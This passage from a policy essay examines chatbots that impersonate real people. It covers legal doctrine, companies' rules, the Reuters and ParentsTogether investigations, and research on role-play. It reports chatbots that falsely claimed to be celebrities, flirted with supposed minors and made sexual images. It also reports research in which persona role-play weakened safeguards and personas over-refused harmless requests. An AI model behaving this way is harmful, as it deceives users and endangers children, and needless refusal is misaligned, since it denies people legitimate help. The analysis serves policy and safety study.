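Banning only unauthorised personas would be worse, because a head of government running for re-election could approve a chatbot that praised her and have the comedian's parody in Case A shut down. An American court would very likely see that as favouring one viewpoint. Brazil avoids the problem by forbidding authorised personas too, but a total ban restricts even more speech and would have little chance of being upheld in the United States. European courts, which weigh free expression against other interests, might accept a broader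 rule.

A duty to disclose would have a better chance in court. Judge Mendez's strongest objections were to a notice so large that it covered the video and to a rule that singled out satire. One line at the start of a chat, saying that the candidate has not approved it, takes up little room. If the duty applied to friendly and hostile personas alike, and only where a reasonable voter might otherwise think the candidate had approved the answers, it would not cover obvious parody. It might still fail, because Mendez held that even a purely factual notice faces strict scrutiny when the speech isn't commercial.

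The state could also argue, as California could not, that correction by other speakers works least well for private chats. Judges Mendez and Park both preferred to rely on other speakers to correct a fake. That is plausible for a video that millions of people can see and criticise, but nobody else can rebut an answer that only one voter has read. A court might accept a modest disclosure rule for that reason.

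But disclosure wouldn't stop the civic group's chatbot in Case D from promising to reopen the factory. Voters would know the candidate hadn't approved the chatbot, but some would still assume the promise came from her record. The group could reduce that risk by linking each answer to its source and publishing the answers, with voters' personal details removed. The candidate, her opponent and local reporters could then see what the chatbot had said about the factory and correct any errors before the vote.

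## What companies' rules say and what their chatbots do

OpenAI took Dean.Bot offline in January 2024 by enforcing its own rules. A company can act within hours, without going to court, even against chatbots that no law covers. But it writes the rules and decides when to apply them, and the person imitated usually can't sue just because the company ignored its own policy.

### OpenAI's two sets of rules

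OpenAI has separate rules for its customers and its models. The customer rules, *Usage policies* (2026), have been in force since 20 November and prohibit impersonation in the same line as fraud, scams and spam. They also bar customers from using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The likeness rule therefore requires consent mainly when somebody might be fooled, which is close to the view that only falsehood is wrong.

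This leaves a lot of room for personas made without permission. The policy has no exception for parody, but the comedian's chatbot in Case A would probably be allowed because nobody would mistake it for the politician. The writing coach in Case B might be allowed too, if its maker said clearly that the author wasn't involved. New York law could still require the author's written consent, and OpenAI warns customers that its rules don't replace legal requirements.

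The ban on "non-consensual intimate content" should rule out a sexually explicit version of the actress in Case C, though it's less clear that it covers flirting. The civic group in Case D could say that it only informs voters, so the ban on political campaigning doesn't apply, but its chatbot comes close to impersonation when it promises to reopen the factory.

A private person's best protection is the privacy rule that customers may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private or sensitive information about people without their authorisation. Someone who uploads a colleague's messages to build a copy of her could break this rule even if nobody else sees it.

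The second set of rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), describes how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, a model should go along with role-play requests and should not pretend to be human. By default, it should also not mislead people, but a developer or user can override this with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer names the model Fred and tells it to hide that it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI approves of the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred."

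In another example, a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics. OpenAI doesn't count these as lies, because the user has no reason to expect the truth. By the same reasoning, a model could play the prime minister for a comedian who asked it to. But this reasoning doesn't cover a stranger who later reads the answer without knowing its source. OpenAI treats deceiving such a reader as misuse by the customer, which it handles under its usage policies.

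This division of work makes some sense, because a model can't tell from a conversation whether an actress has signed a licence. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with uploaded documents. When a user asks for a translation or summary, the model should assume that the user has permission to share the text, since it often lacks the context to check.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later revisions of the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither description mentions imitating real people. The December revision says models should refuse sexualised or violent "immersive roleplay" with teenagers, which would apply whether the character was real or invented. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, so a rule in it is not evidence that the models already follow that rule.

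### How six companies compare

Anthropic, which makes Claude, bars customers from impersonating real people to mislead others about who wrote something. In February 2024 it said political candidates may not use Claude to build chatbots that pretend to be the candidates themselves. Like Brazil's ban, this applies even with the candidate's consent. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks.

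Google's December 2024 policy bars impersonating people "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", though Google may make exceptions for artistic or educational work. xAI's January 2025 policy forbids violating people's publicity rights or depicting them pornographically. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that Meta prohibits "direct impersonation" but accepts celebrity characters that it has labelled as parodies (*Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*). Earlier in August 2025, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines did not stop chatbots from claiming to be real people.

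Companies revise these rules often, so the table gives a date for each.

| Company and date | Is consent required? | Is parody exempt? | Is political impersonation barred? | Is sexual content barred? | Must the chatbot admit to being an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (policies, November 2026; Model Spec, October 2025) | If a likeness could be taken as real | No stated exemption | Yes, along with political campaigning | Non-consensual intimate content | It should not pretend to be human |
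| Anthropic (policy, September 2025; constitution, January 2026; election statement, February 2024) | If people would be misled | No stated exemption | Yes, even if the candidate agrees | Yes, if explicit | Yes, if sincerely asked |
| Google (December 2024) | No, if disclosed | Artistic exceptions possible | If deceptive | Pornographic content | It may not deceptively pass content off as human work |
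| Meta (spokesman's account and internal guidelines, August 2025) | No, if labelled parody | Yes, if labelled | Under the general ban on "direct impersonation" | Nude, intimate or suggestive images | No such rule in the guidelines |
| xAI (January 2025) | Where publicity rights require it | Unclear | Unclear | Pornographic depictions of people | Unclear |
| Character.AI (company statements, 2024–2026) | Impersonation barred | Unclear | Under the general ban on impersonation | Yes, if explicit | Relies on a disclaimer in each chat |

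At all six companies, anyone who wants a persona of themselves removed normally has to find it and complain to the company. Most of the rules also depend on whether somebody is deceived, so a person who objects to even a clearly labeled persona will get little help from them unless it is sexual or political.

### The celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms

On 29 August 2025, after several weeks of testing, Reuters reported finding dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that imitated celebrities, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. None of the celebrities had given permission. Users had made many of the chatbots with Meta's chatbot-building tool.

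A product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three celebrity chatbots herself, including two "parody" versions of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Stone said she had made her chatbots to test the product. Users had interacted with her chatbots more than 10 million times, according to figures displayed on them. That total includes invented characters such as "Brother's Hot Best Friend", so it doesn't show how many people talked to the celebrity versions.

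The chatbots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers. They routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet. When one of the employee's Swift chatbots learned that the tester was single, it asked "Do you like blonde girls, Jeff?" and suggested writing a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". When asked for intimate pictures, chatbots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath. A user had also made a chatbot of Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor. When Reuters asked it for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image and added, "Pretty cute, huh?"

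Stone said Meta's tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any images of child celebrities. He blamed the lingerie pictures on a failure to enforce Meta's policies. Shortly before the story appeared, Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots, some labelled as parody and some not. Stone wouldn't comment on why. Meta had already removed the employee's chatbots soon after Reuters began testing them.

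The parody defence is weak for the Swift chatbots because their lines don't mock or comment on Swift, and a chatbot that claims to be the real singer contradicts its parody label. Under Meta's rule, the label seems to be enough to make a persona a parody. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the chatbots would count as transformative under California law, because they only used the stars' images.

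Believing a chatbot can also endanger the user. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported the death of a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems, who fell on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to New York. The chatbot was a variant of a persona Meta had developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, worried that a user who had become attached to a persona might stalk the real performer.

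The OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025) classifies the case as an "incident" rather than a hazard, meaning that harm has already happened. The entry draws on press coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm what Reuters found.

### Celebrity personas and teenage accounts

A few days later, two American child-safety groups published a more systematic test of Character.AI, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (ParentsTogether Action, 2025). Adult researchers opened accounts as five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They chose ten chatbots likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each chatbot for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five minutes. They then spent another 30 to 60 minutes or more with each of the 26 chatbots that were best at keeping a conversation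 going.

In about 50 hours of conversation, the researchers counted 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every four and a half minutes. They classified 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction, 98 as violence or harm to the child or others, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism and hate speech.

Twelve of the 50 chatbots on the researchers' list were based on real people, including the podcaster Joe Rogan, the singer Olivia Rodrigo and the American football player Patrick Mahomes. The researchers did not count these chatbots' harmful replies separately, so the report does not show whether celebrity personas behaved better or worse than fictional ones.

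The Mahomes chatbot told a supposed 15-year-old that it had smoked marijuana and offered him cannabis gummies. When the boy said that his father wanted to shoot up the factory that had fired him, it replied that this was "definitely understandable". The Rogan chatbot agreed with the same boy that women inventing rape allegations for money was a "real problem". The groups were mainly concerned about children, but these replies also wrong the men imitated. For example, a teenager who believed them would think that Mahomes gives drugs to children.

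The report also quotes personas of the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan, though neither is on the list of 50. Both chatbots had voices that closely resembled those of the real people. The Roan chatbot told a supposed 14-year-old that "Age is just a number" when explaining why they could be in a relationship. Character.AI told the *Washington Post* that users had created the two chatbots and that it had removed them. In November 2025, the company stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s.

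### How much a test can establish

Both investigations show that the chatbots could behave this way despite the companies' safeguards, but not how often it happens to ordinary users, because the testers chose which chatbots to talk to and what to say. ParentsTogether Action acknowledges that its researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics to see how a chatbot would respond. The researchers also spent the most time with the most talkative chatbots, which may be more likely to say something harmful.

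The total also depends on what counts as harm. The researchers' categories include a chatbot suggesting sex to a child, but also excessive praise, asking for more time together and failing to challenge a stereotype. They counted 669 harmful replies but didn't give the total number of replies, so the percentage that were harmful can't be calculated. Measuring the risk to an average teenager would require a random sample of real conversations, which only the company could provide.

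These limits matter less for judging whether a company enforces a particular rule. Meta's tools were not supposed to produce any picture of a child celebrity, but Reuters got one by asking for a picture of a teenage actor at the beach. That request needed no technical trick, so other users had probably made similar ones.

Short tests can also make chatbots look safer than they are. In a test published in January, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) found that safeguards on AI therapy characters, which were not based on real people, weakened over longer conversations. Two characters eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants and drew up a personalised plan for doing so. In Vanniall's test, Meta's Muse first refused and then complied, so a tester who stopped at the refusal would have reported that the rule worked.

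### Why forbidden personas stay online

The most obvious difficulty is the number of user-made chatbots. Character.AI had 18 million, according to ParentsTogether Action. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 300,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 150 people. When the researchers published their own chatbot, it went live immediately, with no sign of a safety review.

An automatic filter is much cheaper but easy to get around. One of the chatbots on the researchers' list was called "Elons Muskes", which a filter looking for the exact name "Elon Musk" would miss. A looser filter would catch it, but would also catch more people with similar names. Users can also leave the name out. In August 2025, many people would have recognized "a newly engaged blonde pop star from Nashville", and a photograph or an uploaded voice could remove any doubt.

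A company could use a language model to check whether each description refers to a real person. This would probably work well for celebrities, because the model's training data includes so much about them. It wouldn't work for "Sarah from accounts", who isn't in that data. Even when the model correctly identifies somebody, it can't determine whether that person gave permission.

Filters also tend to check messages one at a time, so a celebrity persona that never uses a forbidden word could spend an hour telling a child that they are in love. During the Character.AI tests, filters blocked some sexual messages, but the chatbots kept flirting. One chatbot playing an invented artist responded to a blocked message by urging a supposed 12-year-old to move to a "private chat".

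Because filters miss so much, companies rely on complaints, and the person imitated has to find the persona first. In October 2024, Drew Crecente learned from an internet alert that someone had made a Character.AI chatbot of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. The company removed it for breaking its impersonation rule. An alert can find a public page that spells the name correctly, but not a misspelt name or a private persona. Even after a successful complaint, the same user can often build another copy in a few minutes.

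Complaints also work much better for people who can attract attention. Meta removed the chatbots when Reuters was about to publish, and Character.AI removed its versions of Chalamet and Roan after the researchers' tests. Both companies can truthfully say that they remove personas that break their rules. A schoolgirl whose classmates have made a chatbot of her has to use the ordinary complaint form, and neither investigation tested how quickly a company responds to those complaints.

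The company may also pass responsibility to the user. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, people who build customised versions of ChatGPT are "solely responsible" for the instructions they write and the resulting output. That settles responsibility between the builder and OpenAI, but the person imitated never agreed to it, and a court could still hold OpenAI liable. Meta has an even weaker case for blaming users, because one of its own product leaders built some of the chatbots.

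Sometimes no company is able to act. In August 2025 OpenAI released two text-only models that customers can run on their own computers. If somebody uses one to imitate a former partner, no platform hosts the conversations, and the former partner may have nobody to complain to except the person who made the imitation.

Platforms could ask for proof of permission whenever somebody publishes a chatbot with a real person's name, photograph or voice, and let makers of parodies apply for an exception. They could also let people search for personas of themselves, including under misspelt names, and block new copies of personas already removed. These steps would probably have caught most of the celebrity chatbots that Reuters found, but they would do little for a woman whose colleague has built a private copy of her under a made-up name.

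## Whether real people should be played under stricter rules than fictional characters

Platforms could do more to find personas of real people, but someone also has to decide what those personas may say. A chatbot playing a fictional detective can invent a childhood, a romance and an opinion on tax without wronging anyone. It is less clear that a chatbot playing a living senator should have the same freedom, and the answer depends partly on how language models play roles.

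### How a model plays a role

A model is first trained to predict how all sorts of text continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a model can continue well only if it has learned something about how Obama thinks and talks. The model learns about characters in novels in the same way. Later training teaches it to play a helpful assistant by default. On this account, the assistant is itself a role, and a persona chatbot replaces it with another role. Marks and colleagues find the account useful but are unsure how complete it is.

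*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a language model to a performer in improvised theatre. The model starts with many possible versions of a character and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, whereas an actor in a scripted play studies one character in advance.

Suppose a user asks a simulated senator about her first job, which she has never discussed in public. Waitress and lifeguard would both fit what the model has learned about her, so it writes one of them and usually repeats that answer for the rest of the chat. The next user may get the other answer. This would be good improvisation for an invented senator, but a real senator had a particular first job, and the model has no way to determine what it was.

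### How far the record supports a persona

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why models make mistakes about people when little has been written about them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because their training text repeats it so often, but another person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. The share of such facts that appear only once in the training text sets a rough lower limit on how often a model will get facts of that kind wrong, unless it admits that it doesn't know. A persona chatbot can't easily admit this without breaking character, because people are expected to know their own birthdays.

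The interview tests by Li and colleagues show a similar pattern for named public figures. When they extended three of their methods from 100 people with large archives to all 1,000, the share of answers that contradicted the record rose by 27 to 40 percent. The model had an average of 1,375 archived answers to draw on for each of the first 100 people, and 437 for each of the other 900. Questions about a person's background and social roles produced contradictions in roughly 16 to 23 percent of answers, compared with under 3.5 percent for questions about beliefs and goals. The lower rate is probably less reassuring than it looks, because vague statements, such as one about valuing hard work, are hard to contradict.

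A model may also have much more information about a politician's party than about the politician. Kreutner and colleagues gave a small model only the names of members of the European Parliament, and it scored 0.681 at predicting their votes, barely better than always guessing the most common vote. Adding each member's national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding everything else about them raised it only to 0.728. If the candidate in Case D (the voter-information chatbot) had disagreed with her party about factory closures, a chatbot without her speeches on the subject might well give voters the party's position instead of hers.

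The same problem affects private people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the 19 studies that found only weak correlations between survey-based personas and the people they copied. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, those personas scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for personas built from 14 demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. Adding the full survey answers made the model somewhat better at predicting how people differed from one another, but barely brought its answers closer to theirs.

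Opinions are also easier to simulate than decisions. *SimBench* (2025) found that models reproduced answers to opinion surveys better than choices involving risk or moral dilemmas, though it tested them on groups, not named individuals. Voters often want to know what a candidate will decide, so they may rely on a persona for answers it is less likely to get right.

### Whether playing a role weakens a model's safeguards

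Companies train their assistants to refuse dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people in distress. If this behaviour belongs to the assistant character, a model might lose some of it when it plays somebody else. Experiments suggest this happens, though it depends on the role.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that tracks how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona. The further it had moved while playing a role, the more likely it was to answer the next harmful question. The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. When the researchers kept the internal activity of two of the models within its normal range, harmful answers to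 a set of role-based attacks fell by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the boss from *The Office*, in conversations of more than 100 exchanges. At first, the models complied with more harmful requests in character than they did without a role, and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversations continued, they drifted back towards their default behaviour and refused more of the harmful requests.

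By contrast, when the Consumer Federation of America tested therapy characters, their safeguards weakened over time. The difference may be due to what the conversations were about. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used prepared questions about the character or everyday tasks, whereas people confide in a therapy character. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures moved models away from their usual assistant persona even when nobody had given them a role.

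Some roles make a model safer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 53 to 71 percent on one test. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, training a model for role-play weakened its safety only with some personas and scenarios.

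These experiments used fictional characters and general types such as "consultant", so they don't show whether a model is less safe when it plays a real person. They are a good reason to keep a model's ordinary safeguards for every persona. The case for treating real people differently has to rest on how being simulated affects them.

### The case for equal rules

Some people think companies should judge a chatbot by the harm it does, regardless of whom it portrays. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself is just as dangerous when it plays a wizard as when it plays a famous footballer. Neither the Florida lawsuit over a boy's death nor Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie concerns a chatbot known to portray a real person. A company that concentrated on real people might neglect the invented companions that cause much of the harm.

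Applying the same rules to real people and fictional characters would still protect the people portrayed. If a chatbot falsely tells voters that a candidate took a bribe, a general rule against damaging falsehoods covers it. Moderators could act on an abusive chatbot without first finding out whether "Sarah from accounts" exists, and comedians would not need to prove that their work deserved an exception.

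But rules about harm often take effect only after somebody notices it, and the person portrayed usually can't see the conversations. Equal rules also don't easily cover Case C, the flirtatious companion with an actress's voice, because its users are content and believe nothing false about her. A supporter of equal rules could count the unwanted intimacy as a harm to the actress. But an invented character can't suffer that harm, so the company would again have to ask whether the persona portrays a real person.

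### The case for stricter rules

Nobody can defame a fictional character, sexualise her against her will or misquote her to voters. A model can give an imaginary detective a brother in prison without misrepresenting anyone, but if it invents the same detail for a real senator, it makes a false claim about two people. Filling every gap with something plausible makes a model good at fiction, but it is a fault when the model plays a real person.

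A developer who releases a persona of a living person knows that it will invent things about that person, who will rarely be able to find out what they are. It seems fair to ask the developer to prevent this, since the person can do so little about it afterwards. This argument holds even if no particular answer causes harm.

Some researchers who work on role-playing systems treat real people differently from fictional characters. *Staying In Character* (2026), which describes a memory system for characters from novels, discourages using it to simulate identifiable people. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) warns that adapting personas to real individuals would require explicit consent and stronger protections. Li and colleagues did simulate real people, but they say their work is not intended for deploying a chatbot as one of those people. These restrictions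 appear in ethics statements, which do not bind others who copy the methods.

However, applying the same strict rules to every real person would restrict the comedian in Case A, whose free chatbot mocks a head of government, as much as the company that cloned the actress's voice. Politicians would benefit most from such rules, although they need the protection less than anyone else.

### The case for graded rules

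A third possibility is to make the rules stricter or looser according to the person's consent, how realistic the persona is, what it talks about, who will see it and how public the person's role is. A text chatbot could answer from a finance minister's budget speeches without his consent, because his budgets affect everyone. It would need a stronger justification to use his cloned voice, and a much stronger one to discuss his marriage. An office worker has no public role, so a chatbot of her would start under strict rules whatever it discussed.

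Germany's Constitutional Court used a similar sliding scale in its ruling on the novel *Esra*. A graded approach can also account for the fact that text alone may be realistic. In a game run by Wellyanto and colleagues, a program and some of a researcher's friends each tried to imitate the researcher in a text chat. Other people who knew the researcher found the program more convincing than the friends in 7 of 10 rounds, though with so few rounds this could be chance.

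But graded rules are hard to predict and apply. A moderator with one minute for each chatbot can't weigh five factors, and two moderators might weigh them differently. This is a good reason to turn the factors into a few fixed rules with clear exceptions. With that change, grading is the best of the three approaches, because it is hard to explain what is wrong in Case C under equal rules, and uniformly strict rules would forbid Case A.

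### Three hard cases

Suppose a chatbot plays "Chancellor Max Holm", who shares the real chancellor's home town, catchphrases and latest scandal. Holm is still a real-person persona, because users can tell who he is. The novel *Primary Colors* (1996) disguised Bill Clinton in the same way, as a governor called Jack Stanton, and readers recognised him. But users can tell from the new name that the portrayal is partly invented. The chatbot should therefore have the same freedom as satire or fiction, unless its answers read like information about the real chancellor. A developer who offers Holm as a sexual companion should not get this freedom, since the resemblance would be the main attraction.

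An actor's fictional role raises a different problem, because a studio may own the character while the face belongs to the actor. In the 1990s, a company licensed by the studio put robots resembling two of the regular drinkers from *Cheers* in airport bars themed on the show. The actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger sued, and in 1997 a federal appeals court let their claims proceed despite the studio's licence. Rules for a chatbot of such a character could also separate the character from the actor. The actor has little reason to object to what the character says about life in the bar, because it is fiction. A realistic copy of the actor's face or voice should require the actor's consent, and so should any sexual scene that uses either one. If the chatbot has a cartoon portrait and an ordinary synthetic voice, it could follow the rules for fictional characters, although the developer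 might still need the studio's permission.

In the third case, a user opens the parody of a head of government for a laugh, returns every evening and is soon telling it about his divorce. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) uses the term "bleed" for emotions that carry over from role-play into everyday life. One of its examples is the journalist Kevin Roose, who played along with a chatbot as if it were conscious and came away deeply unsettled. Chatbots don't yet have familiar ways of separating fiction from reality, as novels and films do.

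The parody may also become less reliable as the user confides in it, if emotional disclosures affect a persona as they affected the models Lu and colleagues tested. The chatbot should therefore stop speaking as the politician when the user sincerely wants advice or comfort. Ending the conversation might distress him, so the chatbot could instead say, "I'm an AI, not the Prime Minister, but I'm happy to keep talking about this."

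### A graded set of rules

The following rules combine the four views and do not describe existing law. Developers could apply them as alignment constraints, which are limits that training, instructions or filters place on a model's behaviour. A model's ordinary safeguards would still apply to every persona, real or invented.

A chatbot speaking as a living person should not make up facts, promises or endorsements, even flattering ones. The falsehood view supports this rule because users may believe what they read, and the consent view supports it because the person never agreed to the statements. The commercial view adds a reason to forbid invented endorsements, because endorsements are worth money. The speech view supports an exception for satire and fiction that no reasonable user would take as information.

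If a chatbot answers from the record, it should distinguish recorded views from guesses and give a source and date for each recorded view. This rule comes from the falsehood view. Dates matter because people change. When Guo and colleagues added older messages to their simulation of a volunteer, the simulation improved until the messages went back about eight years, then became slightly worse.

When the record doesn't answer a question, the chatbot should switch to describing the person in the third person. If asked about the factory in Case D, it could reply, "She has argued that the state should lend money to struggling plants, but she hasn't commented on this one." The falsehood and consent views both support the switch, and the speech view gives little reason to oppose it, because the voter still gets all the information the civic group has.

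A retrieval system measures how closely a question matches the archive, which gives it a rough signal for when to switch. Guo and colleagues' system ignored stored messages with a similarity below 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The model also has to check that the passage answers the question, because a question about one factory may closely match a speech about another.

No chatbot should play a living person in a sexual or romantic exchange unless that person is an adult who has agreed to that specific use. This rule depends almost entirely on the consent view, because users often know that the persona is artificial and may pay nothing. It covers only role-play with a user, so crude satire like *Hustler*'s fake interview with Jerry Falwell would remain possible.

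A developer should get a licence before selling conversations under a living person's name, a requirement that comes mainly from the commercial view. The consent view supports a similar requirement for realistic copies of a voice or face, except in obvious satire.

Every persona, including a fictional one, should drop its role and speak as an AI when a user sincerely asks whether it is human or whether the person it portrays has approved it. If the model can't tell whether the question is sincere, it can answer truthfully in one sentence and offer to resume the role. This rule comes from the falsehood view and has to override the developer's instructions to stay in role. *Deep Persona* (2026) describes a system designed to keep a persona consistent even when users try to disrupt it, and acknowledges that this aim may conflict with safety.

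During an election, only a candidate's own chatbot should ask for votes in the candidate's name. Any other serious persona of a candidate should disclose that the candidate hasn't approved it, and its operator should publish its answers with voters' personal details removed. No persona should give polling dates or places except by linking to the election authority. The falsehood view supports these limits. The speech view supports exempting obvious parody from all of them except the rule on polling information. It also supports allowing candidates to run chatbots of themselves, which Brazil forbids.

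Consent would relax most of these rules. An author who licensed the writing coach in Case B could let it tell subscribers "I would cut this paragraph", even though she had never read their drafts. Her consent would not let the chatbot claim to be human, because that rule protects the user. Publishing any persona of a private person should require that person's consent, since the public has no comparable interest in hearing from them. People could still freely rehearse a brief conversation with a simulated boss, provided they did not upload private messages.

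| Test case | What the chatbot may do | What it may not do | Views that support the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: free parody of a head of government | Boast, dodge questions and announce absurd policies without permission | Give sincere advice as the politician, take part in sexual role-play or give out polling dates | Speech for the jokes; falsehood and consent for the limits |
| B: paid writing coach in an author's name | Explain her published advice in the third person, with sources | Criticise drafts as "I", or sell the service under her name, without a licence | Commercial value, consent and falsehood |
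| C: flirtatious companion with an actress's voice | Offer an invented character with a voice that nobody would recognise as hers | Use her voice or flirt as her unless she has agreed to both | Consent, with some support from commercial value |
| D: voter-information chatbot of a candidate | Report her speeches and votes with dates and links, and say that she hasn't approved the chatbot | Promise to reopen the factory, or ask for votes in her name | Falsehood and consent; speech for access to her record |

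### Whether the rules would shield the powerful

A politician's lawyers might use these rules to attack any chatbot that embarrassed him. But the rules would not require his permission for satire or for answers based on his record. A critic's chatbot could still say, in the third person, that he will probably cut pensions. The rules would mainly stop a serious chatbot from announcing the cut as if he were speaking.

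Models may already portray powerful people who behave badly too favorably. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked models to play 800 fictional characters and scored how well they stayed in character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but decent characters and selfish ones. The models had particular trouble portraying deceit and manipulation. The study did not test real people, but if the same thing happens with them, a chatbot of a dishonest minister may seem more honest than the minister. This is a strong reason to forbid flattering inventions as well as damaging ones, because removing only the damaging ones would make the bias worse.

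### Whether models would refuse harmless requests

Safety rules often make models refuse things they should allow, and roles can make this worse. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, personas refused harmless questions more often as conversations about the character went on. After 102 exchanges, one persona refused to help stage a massacre for a television programme, although it had answered the same question at the start. Another would not give Minnie Mouse's home address. Questions about public or fictional people were among those refused most, so extra rules about real people could easily stop a harmless joke about a president.

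The rules reduce this risk by giving the model an alternative to refusing. If a student asks a simulated central bank governor about a crisis he has never discussed, the chatbot can explain in the third person what his earlier speeches suggest. The rules also cover only living people, so a history class can still debate a simulated Napoleon. Some mistakes will remain, especially with jokes that are only slightly absurd. Before releasing a model, a company should test how often it refuses harmless impressions as well as how often it produces forbidden ones, because a model that refuses everything would produce no forbidden impressions.

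### Whether anyone can tell who is real

A chatbot called "Sarah" might be based on a colleague or on a character from somebody's novel. Even a full name doesn't show whether the persona is a real person, because invented characters can share names with real people by accident. The rule on breaking character and the model's ordinary safeguards don't depend on this distinction, because they apply to every persona.

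For the other rules, a platform can look at what the creator supplies. An uploaded photograph, a voice recording, an archive of private messages or an instruction to act like "my ex" suggests a real person. The platform could then ask the creator who the person is and whether that person has agreed. Creators will sometimes lie, but asking would make it harder for them to claim afterwards that they hadn't thought about it.

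When a platform can't tell whether a character is a real person, it should choose which rules to apply by how much harm a mistake would do. Allowing a sexual chatbot of a real schoolgirl because the platform mistook her for a fictional character does far more harm than wrongly removing an invented comic character until someone reviews the decision. It makes sense to be cautious about sexual content that shows signs of depicting a real person, and to leave doubtful comedy online until someone complains.

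### Whether private companies should limit lawful speech

Much of what these rules forbid is lawful in at least some countries. The First Amendment leaves American companies largely free to decide what their models can produce. But if the few companies with the best models all barred them from imitating politicians, comedians would lose a valuable tool without any legislature having voted on it, and they could not challenge the decision as they could a law.

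Companies should therefore build as few of these limits as possible into the model. Bans on sexual role-play as a real person without their consent, on false polling information and on denying being an AI to a user who sincerely asks are good candidates, because hardly any legitimate work requires these behaviours. Rules on invented statements, voices and licences fit better in the policies of the platforms that publish chatbots, because a person at the platform can examine a licence or a claim of satire. A developer could then use the same model for a licensed writing coach and an unlicensed parody.

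Platforms should also publish their rules, tell creators which rule they have broken and let them appeal to a person who did not make the original decision. The comedian could then at least find out whether the platform had removed his chatbot for giving pension advice as the Prime Minister or for making fun of him, though he would not have the protection of a court.
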